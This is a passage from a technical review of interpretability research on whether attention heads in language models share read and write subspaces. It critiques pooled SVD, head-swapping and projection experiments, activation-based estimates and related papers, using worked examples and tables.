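These lists contain 8.9 induction heads and 7.0 previous-token heads on average. The paper's main text gives nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads, so it seems to have swapped the two figures. In Falcon-7B, only one previous-token head passed the screening, so results from that model can't show whether several previous-token heads share a subspace. A few previous-token heads, such as head 9.3 in GPT-2 small, are in layers too late to feed any induction head on the list. They may have matched induction heads that the limit of ten excluded.

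### When pooling ranks a private direction first

Pooled SVD ranks directions by total squared gain across heads, and a large total can come from a single head. Suppose head A reads $e_1$ and $e_2$ with squared gains of 4 and 8, and head B reads $e_1$ and $e_3$ with squared gains of 1 and 1. The heads share only $e_1$, but the pooled total is 8 for $e_2$ and 5 for $e_1$. A one-dimensional "shared subspace" would therefore be spanned by $e_2$, which B doesn't read.

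Either of two changes corrects the ranking here. One is to divide each head's $W^\top W$ by its trace, the head's total squared gain, so that all heads have equal weight. The other is to ignore the gains and average the projection matrices onto the heads' read subspaces.

| Direction | Head A | Head B | Raw total | Total after dividing by trace | Average projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
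| $e_2$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Dividing by the trace corrects only for differences in overall size between heads. If A's squared gains were 1 and 11 instead of 4 and 8, $e_2$ would come first even after the correction, with 0.92 against 0.58. Still, size differences are likely to matter in GPT-2 small, where Yamagiwa and colleagues found that QK matrices get smaller with depth. Four of the model's ten induction heads are in layer 5, and without the correction they probably influence the result more than those in layers 7 to 9.

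Averaging projections would still put $e_1$ first in that case, but, like the projection kernel, it weights a head's weakest directions as heavily as its strongest. One could include only each head's leading directions, but the result would then depend on how many.

An advantage of averaging projections is that the eigenvalues of the average are easy to interpret. Each eigenvalue is the average squared cosine between its eigenvector and the heads' subspaces. It is 1 if the eigenvector lies in every subspace, and 0.1 if it lies in one of ten and is perpendicular to the other nine. For ten unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, the largest eigenvalue should be about 0.33 according to random-matrix theory. Counting the eigenvalues close to 1 would therefore directly estimate how many directions a group of heads shares, but Song and colleagues don't report this count.

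Private directions are less likely to come first when there are more heads. With ten heads, a private direction outranks a shared one only if its squared gain from one head exceeds the shared direction's total from all ten. The bigger risk is that private directions appear further down the ranking, because pooled SVD always returns $r$ directions, however many the heads share. If ten heads share 20 directions and $r$ is 50, at least 30 of the directions in $V$ are not shared by all ten heads. Computing $\lVert W_{QK,k}\, v \rVert^2$ for each head and each column $v$ of $V$ would show whether many heads contribute to a direction or only one.

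### Swapping matrices between heads

Zhong takes the strong pairwise matching as a sign of shared global structure. Subspaces can overlap in pairs without all sharing a common direction, so this interpretation needs a separate test, for which the researchers ran two kinds of intervention.

In the shuffling experiment, they randomly permuted the QK matrices among the selected induction heads. As a control, they replaced each QK matrix with one from a random head outside this group. They did the same with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads. They then gave the model 50 sequences, each made of three copies of a random segment, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct tokens in the third copy, leaving out the first few.

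Shuffling matrices within the list reduced these probabilities only slightly, while bringing in matrices from outside the list reduced them much more. Song and colleagues conclude that the QK matrices of induction heads are approximately exchangeable, and that the OV matrices of previous-token heads are too.

This result is striking because the heads are in different layers and process different versions of the stream. But exchangeable heads don't need to share a subspace. Suppose one previous-token head writes to plane P and another writes to plane Q, where P and Q have no direction in common, and one induction head reads P while another reads Q. If the induction heads swap QK matrices, each reads the plane the other used to read. Both planes still contain the previous token, so copying works as well as before.

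Private channels of this kind would cause trouble only when the layers were in the wrong order. For example, an induction head in layer 5 can't use a matrix tuned to the output of a previous-token head in layer 8, because layer 8 runs later. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads of both kinds are spread over several layers, so a random permutation should create some of these mismatches if the channels were private. The mild loss is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence for sharing.

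A better test would leave only one previous-token head active and try each induction head's QK matrix in turn. If the group shares a subspace, all the matrices should work with that previous-token head, whereas only one should work if the channels are private.

The control is also weak because most heads outside the list don't detect repeated tokens, so inserting their matrices removes that function along with any shared subspace. And some models have few heads to shuffle. Falcon-7B has only one previous-token head on its list, so permuting the list changes nothing, and a random permutation of Mistral-7B's two heads leaves both in place half the time.

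### Keeping or removing the subspace

The projection experiment tests $V$ itself. The researchers edited the 25% of heads with the highest induction scores, using one of two replacements:

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^\top, \qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} (I - V V^\top).$$

After the first edit, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK} V V^\top x_j$ (up to the usual scaling). The head's keys now depend only on the part of $x_j$ inside the bridge subspace, while its queries are unchanged. After the second edit, the keys depend only on the part outside it. For GPT-2 small, the researchers varied $r$ and highlighted the result at 50. For the other models, they set $r$ to about a twentieth of the residual stream's dimension.

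Keeping only the subspace slightly reduced accuracy on the third copy of the segment, while removing it greatly reduced accuracy. Song and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains nearly all the information about copying. They report similar results for the indirect object task, repeating a list of lowercase words in capitals, and sorting words into categories after seeing examples.

The heavy loss after removing $V$ isn't surprising, because $V$ consists of the directions to which the induction heads' keys respond most strongly. Removing it would damage those heads whether or not they shared anything. Similarly, no other subspace of the same size preserves more of these heads' total squared gain, so the "keep" edit gives them the best chance of still working. A mild loss of accuracy could also hide a larger change in the correct token's probability, because accuracy only requires that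 token to remain the most likely.

The paper doesn't describe a control with random subspaces of the same dimension. In GPT-2 small, a random 50-dimensional subspace contains on average 6.5% of a vector's squared length. Keeping only this subspace would shrink attention scores to about 6.5% of their size, and removing it would leave about 93.5%. A random subspace would therefore probably show the opposite pattern, because keeping only it would do heavy damage and removing it would do little. This control would confirm that the choice of subspace matters, but it wouldn't show that the heads share the subspace. Pooling ten heads that have nothing to do with copying would be a stricter control, since trained heads of many kinds may read the same prominent directions.

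The size of $r$ is a more serious problem. Each head in Llama2-7B has 128 internal dimensions, so its keys can respond to at most 128 directions, but $r$ is 200. By the ideal equation, $\mathcal{V}$ can't have more dimensions than a single head can read, so a 200-dimensional estimate must include directions that some of the heads don't use. It could also hold 20 private directions for each of the ten induction heads, so keeping such a subspace could preserve copying even if the heads shared nothing.

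How plausible this is depends on how many dimensions one induction head needs. Suppose it has to tell one token from 24 others, and the tokens' content is spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. The correct token has a cosine of 1 with itself. A rough calculation gives the typical cosine of the closest wrong token:

| $m$ | Closest wrong token |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.27 |

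Two dimensions are clearly too few. This fits the fact that Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component between heads 4.11 and 5.5, both on the list for GPT-2 small. Twenty dimensions would work fairly well, so the Llama2-7B result is compatible with entirely private channels.

GPT-2 small is the most informative case because its 50 dimensions allow only five private directions for each of its ten induction heads. Matching with only five directions would be unreliable, though large gains or several heads attending together could partly compensate. The mild loss in GPT-2 small therefore suggests that the heads share at least some directions. But one or two heads may do most of the copying, and $V$ may mainly contain their directions. Disabling the induction heads one at a time after the "keep" edit would test this.

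The experiment does partly test heads that didn't help define $V$. It edits a quarter of GPT-2 small's heads, or 36, and only ten heads contributed to the stack, so at least 26 edited heads had to work with a subspace estimated from others. In Llama2-7B, it edits 256 heads, and ten contributed. If copying requires some of these other heads, the fact that they still work after the edit is evidence that they share the subspace. The paper doesn't establish that copying requires them, so the ten contributors might be enough on their own.

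A cleaner experiment would estimate $V$ from half of the induction heads, disable those heads, project the other half onto $V$, and measure how much copying remained. No independent group appears to have repeated the shuffling or projection experiments, although Song and colleagues have released their code.

Even a well-established bridge subspace for random tokens might not carry everything that a model copies. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads from concept-level ones, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. The two routes work independently, and disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Copying random tokens requires the token-level route, so tests on such tokens select heads from that route. Concept-level heads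 might use a different subspace or have none in common.

### Heads that share keys by design

In some models, heads share a read subspace by design. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) describes two widespread designs of this kind. One is grouped-query attention, which Qwen2 uses. The other is multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer use the same key and value matrices. Both designs save memory because the model stores fewer keys and values while it generates text.

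Sharing key matrices between heads creates a problem for pooled SVD. If two heads have different query matrices but the same key matrix $W_K$, their QK matrices are $W_{Q,1} W_K^\top$ and $W_{Q,2} W_K^\top$. The row space of each lies in the column space of $W_K$, so the heads satisfy the reading half of the ideal equation even if training has not aligned them.

Falcon-7B seems to be an extreme case. All ten of its listed induction heads are in layer 5, and it is generally known as a multi-query model, though Song and colleagues don't mention this. They say it has 32 heads per layer, which can't be right, because their list includes heads 65 and 69. The residual stream has 4,544 dimensions, or 64 × 71, so if at least 69 heads split it evenly, each has at most 64 dimensions.

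If those ten heads do share one key matrix, their stacked QK matrices have a rank of at most 64, but the researchers used an $r$ of 220. At least 156 of the directions in $V$ would then have a singular value of zero, and which ones the software returned would be arbitrary. The "keep" edit would leave all ten heads unchanged. The "remove" edit would set all their attention scores to zero, so they would attend equally to every available position. Neither outcome would depend on what the model had learned, so the experiment couldn't test the hypothesis for these heads.

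The shuffling experiment has the same problem. Permuting QK matrices among these ten heads would exchange only their queries, because their keys are identical. The control heads would mostly come from other layers and have different key matrices, so permuting them would exchange keys as well. A fair control would use other heads from layer 5.

Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B are usually described as grouped-query models in which every four neighbouring heads share a key matrix. If so, the six induction heads listed for Mistral-7B (heads 4, 6 and 7 of layer 12 and heads 1, 2 and 3 of layer 18) use only two key matrices. The ten listed for Llama3-8B use five, and four of those ten heads are neighbours in layer 5. Stacking one copy of each distinct key matrix would avoid counting sharing imposed by the architecture as evidence of a common subspace. GPT-2 small doesn't have this problem because each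 of its heads has its own key matrix.

Results from these designs do show that heads can work with common subspaces. O'Neill and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch and compared their test losses, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Separate keys and values | One shared set per layer | Shared set plus small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 2.903 | 2.929 | 2.893 |
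| 1.2 billion | 2.530 | 2.573 | 2.509 |
| 2.5 billion | 2.389 | 2.408 | 2.376 |
| 6.3 billion | 2.319 | 2.304 | 2.288 |

The last column is their own design, in which each head's key matrix is the sum of a matrix common to the layer and a low-rank matrix of its own. Like the shared-spike model, it combines a common part with individual variation. Full sharing made the three smaller models slightly worse and the largest slightly better, while the mixed design had the lowest loss at every size. But to keep heads about as diverse as in a standard model, the individual parts needed a rank of roughly 0.36 to 0.43 times the head's dimension. These results also concern heads within a layer, whereas a bridge subspace has to connect heads in different layers.

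Multihead latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 use, is another way to force heads to share subspaces. McCormick explains in *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* that all the heads in a layer of DeepSeek-V3 get their keys and values from a common 512-dimensional projection of the 7,168-dimensional residual stream, and their queries from a common 1,536-dimensional projection. A separate part of each head handles position. The design places no such restriction on what the heads write, so one can check whether they learn to share a write subspace without being forced to.

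McCormick stacked the output matrices of all 128 heads in each layer, took the SVD, and counted the directions needed to preserve 99.9% of the total squared gain. The count was low in roughly the first 10 to 15 layers, but about 80% of the layers had little room for compression. He concludes that forcing the trained model's heads to write to a common subspace of 3,072 or even 4,096 dimensions probably wouldn't work well. Kimi-K2 needed fewer directions throughout.

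Heads in the same layer therefore don't necessarily write to a small common subspace. A functional group of heads could still share one, but it would be hard to detect among 128 heads with many different functions. McCormick mentions that he had more success when he first clustered the heads and then looked for a subspace within each cluster, but he gives no figures.

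## Finding shared subspaces in a model's activations

The SVD of a weight matrix shows which directions a head could use if every input were equally common. Real inputs are far from evenly spread, so some researchers estimate subspaces from activations instead. They run a model on text, record the vectors at some point in the network, and look for the directions along which those vectors vary.

For a single head, the two kinds of estimate are closely related. If the attention-weighted inputs to a head have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then its outputs have covariance

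$$W_{OV}\, \Sigma\, W_{OV}^\top.$$

Estimating the subspace from the weights amounts to setting $\Sigma$ to the identity, so it can underrate a direction that has a small gain but a large input, as in the earlier 10-dimensional example. It can also overrate a direction. If the toy head's weak input never varied, its outputs would all lie on a line, but the estimate would still give the plane that the head can write to.

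Activation estimates show which directions are active on a particular corpus, not all those the weights permit. They also have two weaknesses as evidence that heads share a subspace. First, because the residual stream is a sum, its activations don't show which heads wrote to a direction. If two heads write to perpendicular directions but their outputs rise and fall together, the sum varies along a single diagonal line that looks like a shared direction. Second, a direction can vary a great deal without any later component reading it. Showing that the model uses the direction requires an intervention, which risks the patching illusion.

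### The dimension of attention outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (a third Wang), measured how many directions each part of a model fills. They collected 10 million vectors from each part, subtracted the average vector, and took the SVD. To summarise the singular values $\sigma_k$, they used the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

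This equals the number of dimensions if all the singular values are equal. If there are only two singular values, 3 and 1, it is 1.75.

The combined output of an attention layer had an effective rank of about 60% of the residual stream's dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and for the stream itself. The gap appeared across layers, datasets and four model families (GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3). An effective rank of 60% doesn't mean that the other 40% of directions are empty, or that 60% of them hold a fixed share of the variance, so the researchers also report two direct counts. These are given here for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions.

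| Activations | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | 100% | 96.9% |

For the last column, they deleted the activations completely, which made the model's predictions worse, then restored the strongest directions until they had undone 99% of the damage. Deleting one attention layer's output presumably does far less damage than deleting the whole stream. If so, the remaining 1% is a smaller absolute loss for attention, which makes the standard stricter, and attention still meets it with fewer directions.

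To find the cause, the researchers split the output's variance along each direction into two factors, how much the heads' internal vectors vary and how strongly the output matrix $W_O$ amplifies that variation. The strongest directions mostly followed the internal vectors, while $W_O$ was the main reason the weakest directions were weak. The researchers suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap and so fill less than the whole stream. This is plausible, but weak directions would also appear if each head had a few small gains of its own. Comparing the write subspaces of different heads would distinguish the two explanations.

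Even if heads within a layer do overlap, that would not show that they communicate through a two-dimensional channel. The 39.1% in the table is about 1,600 dimensions, enough for 800 perpendicular two-dimensional channels, each used by only one pair of heads. Some overlap is also expected between subspaces this large. On average, a direction in one random 1,600-dimensional subspace has 39% of its squared length inside another, compared with 0.05% for two random planes in the same stream. Any two subspaces that each fill 60% of the stream must share at least 820 dimensions.

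The measurements also treat each layer separately, so they don't show whether different layers write to the same directions. One could test this by checking whether the average squared cosine between the leading 1,600 directions of two layers is well above 0.39.

The low rank matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a dictionary of a million directions for Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs, 87% never activated. Starting all the directions inside the subspace that the outputs occupy, and changing the optimiser, reduced this to below 1%. The researchers say they haven't established why low rank leads to unused directions.

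### Splitting the stream into independent blocks

Huang and Hahn (2026) make a much finer division in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, splitting the whole stream at a given layer into perpendicular blocks without using labels. They start from the idea that many features exclude each other. For example, the previous token may be "the" or "under", but not both. A model can pack such features into a few dimensions because they never interfere, while features that often occur together need directions closer to perpendicular.

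They first checked this reasoning in a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, the network represented the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. The separation was less clean when each group was inactive three-quarters of the time, since features from different groups were then rarely active together.

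To find such blocks without knowing the features, Huang and Hahn train a rotation matrix $R$ and cut the rotated vector $Rh$ into blocks. They call the method neighbour distance minimisation. Writing $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ for block $s$ of the $n$-th rotated activation, the quantity they minimise is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_s \sum_n \min_{m \neq n} \big\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_m^{(s)} \big\rVert,$$

which is the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, added up over the blocks. Suppose a three-dimensional space holds three mutually exclusive features in the horizontal plane and two on the vertical axis. If one block is the horizontal plane, every point in it lies on one of three lines, and its neighbours are close. A block that combines one horizontal axis with the vertical axis mixes two independent features, so the points spread over the whole plane and their neighbours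 are further away.

The objective also has a rough justification from information theory. Statisticians can estimate the entropy of a set of points from the distances to their nearest neighbours. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the full vector, so reducing each block's entropy reduces the total correlation, which measures how much the blocks depend on each other. The link is loose because the standard entropy estimate takes the logarithms of the distances and multiplies by the dimension of each block, and the objective does neither.

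The blocks in GPT-2 small start with 32 dimensions each. During training, the researchers repeatedly estimate the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and merge pairs whose mutual information exceeds a threshold. This recovered the true groups almost exactly in small artificial networks, but returned five blocks in a larger one with 400 features in four groups.

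The validation of the blocks in GPT-2 small used two circuits that earlier researchers had traced. One performs indirect object identification, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Each test replaced one block at a time with its value from a sentence that differed in a single piece of information, and measured how much the output changed. A Gini coefficient then summarises how unevenly the effect is spread over blocks, from 0 if all blocks have the same effect to close to 1 if a single block has nearly all of it.

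| Information | Layer | Their method | Clustered autoencoder features | PCA, better ordering | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Position of repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Position of repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

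Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance. The researchers also computed the coefficients after dividing each effect by the block's dimension or by its variance, because a block with more dimensions or variance has a larger effect for that reason alone. Averaged over all three versions, their method scores 0.71 and the clustered autoencoder features score 0.56. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 24 settings compared on these same tests, but 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56.

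The choice of text also affected the score, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61 under the same settings when the activations came from OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's training data. The weights were identical in both cases, so at least some of what the method finds depends on the corpus.

### The previous-token block and flow between layers

The previous-token result is the most relevant to the bridge subspace. Huang and Hahn patched the stream after layer 4, after the circuit's previous-token heads have written to it and before its induction heads read from it. One 64-dimensional block had an effect of 3.60 on the model's preference between the names, and the next-largest effect was 0.03. They confirmed on ordinary text that this block mostly encodes the previous token. Information from more than one previous-token head therefore ends up in a small part of the stream, as the bridge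 hypothesis predicts.

The previous-token block is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than it first appears, because the method merges subspaces that contain a lot of information about each other. It would therefore merge two perpendicular subspaces if two heads wrote the same token in them. The block has 64 dimensions and blocks started at 32, so it was formed by a merger. It could be one subspace that the heads share, or two subspaces with the same content, each used by a different head. Measuring each head's write subspace would show which. Comparing the block with the 50-dimensional subspace that Song and colleagues estimated from weights would also be a useful check on both methods. Two random subspaces of these sizes would have a summed squared cosine of about 4 out of 50.

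The starting size also means that the method can't isolate a one- or two-dimensional channel. In layer 8, the block with the largest effect on the position of the repeated name has 32 dimensions, but nearly all the activations in it point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length. This fits the narrow position signal that Merullo and colleagues found, though the block has many more dimensions than the signal.

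Huang and Hahn tried to interpret every block in two layers of GPT-2 small, with these results:

| Content | Dimensions after layer 4 | Dimensions after layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and recent context | 512 | 416 |
| Previous token | 64 | – |
| Repetition | 64 | – |
| Output of induction heads | – | 64 |
| Topic | 32 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 | 32 |
| Syntactic role | – | 64 |
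| Unclear | 64 | 128 |

The change from a previous-token block to an induction block fits the order of the induction circuit. However, the researchers train a separate rotation for each layer and don't trace how one layer's blocks feed the next. They propose doing so by checking which blocks each head's weights read from and write to. This would combine the two kinds of estimate and show directly whether several heads write to the previous-token block.

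They examined information flow most closely in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. The model can answer "Literature" by copying from the statement or "Physics" from what it learned in training. In layer 11, a 256-dimensional block affected only the use of learned knowledge, and a 64-dimensional block affected only copying. A third block also affected learned knowledge, but seemed to hold facts that attention had brought from other positions. The researchers suggest that MLPs first write a fact to the 256-dimensional block and attention heads then move it to the third block. They caution that nobody has worked out the underlying circuits.

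### Task information in Llama-3-8B

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the part of the stream that carries one kind of information, rather than dividing up the whole stream. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. The paper begins with a linear version of the problem, where the examples satisfy $y_i = w^\top x_i$ and the tasks differ only within a small subspace, so $w = U\beta$ for a matrix $U$ with $r$ perpendicular columns. The prediction then splits exactly into a regression on the $r$ coordinates $U^\top x$ and a leakage term, which comes from correlations between those coordinates and the rest of $x$. The error in estimating $\beta$ depends on $r$, not on the full dimension of $x$. This suggests looking for a small subspace in a transformer,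 though it doesn't show that transformers work the same way.

They ran Llama-3-8B on prompts with 12 examples each, covering 34 factual relations. To estimate the subspace, they collected the stream vectors at the final token of each prompt in a matrix $H$ and the corresponding targets in a matrix $Y$, and took the SVD of the cross-covariance

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^\top Y.$$

The researchers kept enough directions to account for 98% of the total squared singular values, which gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions. They then corrupted the prompts, such as by shuffling the answers in the examples, and patched in activations from the intact prompts at layer 30.

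| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Estimated subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole vector | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In a related test, they moved this part of the activation from a prompt about one relation to a prompt about another, and the answer followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task, about the same as with no patch. The unrelated-task control rules out the possibility that any subspace the model uses heavily would work.

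However, the subspace may carry the answer as well as the task. If $Y$ encoded only which of the 34 relations a prompt used, $C$ would have rank at most 34. The estimate has about twice as many dimensions, so $Y$ must also differ between prompts with the same relation, presumably because their answers differ. The intact and spoiled prompts also ask about the same item, so patching can supply the right answer directly. Taking the patch from a prompt with the same relation but a different country would separate the two explanations. If the subspace carries only the task, the model should still name the capital of the country in the prompt being patched.

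This concern is more serious because the experiment used layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. By that point the output is nearly determined, and hardly any later heads remain to read the subspace. The result is therefore better evidence for a low-dimensional route to the output than for a channel between heads. Patching the whole vector began to help at layers 15 to 20, and repeating the subspace experiment there would give better evidence about communication between heads.

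A linear probe, a regression that predicts $Y$ from $H$, gives the same subspace as the cross-covariance only if the activations are evenly spread in all directions, so Tang and colleagues' claim that the two subspaces would be the same does not hold in general. Suppose one head writes a signal $s$ along the first axis of a plane, and another component adds unrelated noise $n$ to both axes, so the stream holds $(s + n, n)$. The cross-covariance with $s$ points along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the head wrote the signal. But a probe that predicts $s$ points along $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise. Cross-covariance therefore tends to recover a write direction, while a probe tends to recover a read direction, and these can differ greatly even when the heads communicate perfectly.

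*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another estimator, generalised canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions along which several sets of activations agree. Its experiments on Llama-3.1 70B also compare the estimated subspace with random ones of the same dimension. In one experiment, the researchers apply an orthogonal transformation and then transfer the pattern of relations from one context to another. A successful transfer can show that concepts are arranged in the same shape in both contexts, but the concepts may still lie along different directions in each.

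### The global workspace result

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, makes the broadest claim about shared representations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a common workspace that many brain processes can read. The researchers look for a set of representations with a similar function in language models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

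They begin with the words a model might produce. For each layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change to the stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final vector at that position and all later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the way one particular prompt uses it.

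These directions don't define a low-dimensional subspace, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the directions may span the entire stream. The researchers define the "J-space" as all sums of positive multiples of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. For example, with three directions spread evenly around a plane and only one allowed at a time, the J-space is three half-lines. These span the plane, so projecting onto their span would remove nothing, but a typical point in the plane isn't on any of them. In the models they studied, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

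This part is small, but it had a large effect on multi-step answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, it answered 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt. On 50 questions of this type, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

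When a method selects directions by their effect on output words, those directions are expected to affect the output. To address this, the researchers estimated the intermediate concept separately, from average activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they exchanged the outside part while holding the concept's J-space components at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the J-space.

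Another experiment tests whether different computations read the same direction. The researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in the model's activations on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the intended answer, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. This is better evidence that several computations read one direction than any result from the inhibition heads, where each computation might have read its own direction. But the researchers made the swap across a band of layers and at every token position, and they didn't identify which heads or MLPs read the direction.

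Some computations don't depend on the J-space. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French and named a French author when asked for a famous writer in its language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also report that J-space directions generally interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do, which supports the idea of a widely used format. This is a weaker claim than that all heads communicate through one small subspace. Deleting a fixed plane from the residual stream can't test for such a format, because the J-space consists of a few directions that differ for each input.

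### Computations spread over several heads

All methods that pool matrices head by head assume that a head is a meaningful unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) challenges this assumption with transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the trained model represents them in perpendicular subspaces. A head may specialise in one factor, but often several heads combine to handle one factor, or one head contributes to several.

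This is possible because the task only constrains the sum of the heads' outputs. For example, suppose two heads attend to three earlier positions with weights $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$. Their OV matrices can have different gains in the subspaces of two factors, F and G.

| Factor | Gain of head 1 | Gain of head 2 | Combined weights on the three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ |
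| G | 2 | −1 | $(1, 0.4, -0.4)$ |

Neither head's attention pattern matches what the model computes for either factor. For G, the combined weights include a negative number, which no single softmax can produce. The paper introduces effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with OV matrices in this way and recovers the theoretically expected computation even when the individual heads look uninterpretable. Heads in real language models may be more specialised than those in these artificial ones, as the indirect object circuit suggests. But separate subspaces, such as Huang and Hahn's blocks, don't imply separate heads.

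In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces instead of treating heads as units. The SVD also gives such a sum, but here the pieces needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. They train the pieces so that, for any given input, all but a few can be removed without changing the model's output, even when an adversarial procedure chooses which of these to remove and by how much. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

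In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single rank-one piece can read one direction of the stream and pass the result to many heads, which then share exactly the same read direction. However, the researchers also report that previous-token behaviour uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit, which determines what the heads move. Heads may therefore jointly determine where to attend while moving content through separate subspaces.

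The shared read directions favor pooling, which can detect a direction that is weak in every single head. But the separate OV subspaces are a problem for the ideal form of the common bridge, in which all the previous-token heads write to the same subspace. If each head instead moves a different part of the token's content, pooling their matrices returns the union of their subspaces, and an induction head that reads the whole union will still copy successfully. Swapping OV matrices within a layer wouldn't reveal the difference, because when the heads involved all attend to the previous token, the sum of their outputs stays the same whatever subspaces they write to. This is another weakness of the shuffling experiment by Song and colleagues, although some of their swaps were between layers, where the sum does change.

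Pooling output matrices also ignores signs. If two heads attend to the same position and one writes $2x$ along a direction while the other writes $-2x$, the stream receives nothing, but the pooled squared gain is 8. Summing the heads' actual outputs on a body of text before taking the SVD, as Wang, Ge and colleagues do for whole layers, would avoid this. But the sum doesn't show which heads contributed, so one would have to remove heads one at a time and check which leading directions shrink.

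## Concepts, rules and the linear representation hypothesis

The previous sections discussed directions that heads use, regardless of their meaning. Most research on what directions mean relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts such as gender, tense or language as directions or linear subspaces of its internal vectors. Song and colleagues present their bridge hypothesis as an extension of this claim. The two hypotheses fit together well, but either could be true without the other.

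In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The term covers claims of very different strength. The survey adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because even if one concept is not represented as a direction, others might be.

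Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact concept. One of their examples is a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

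### One direction per concept

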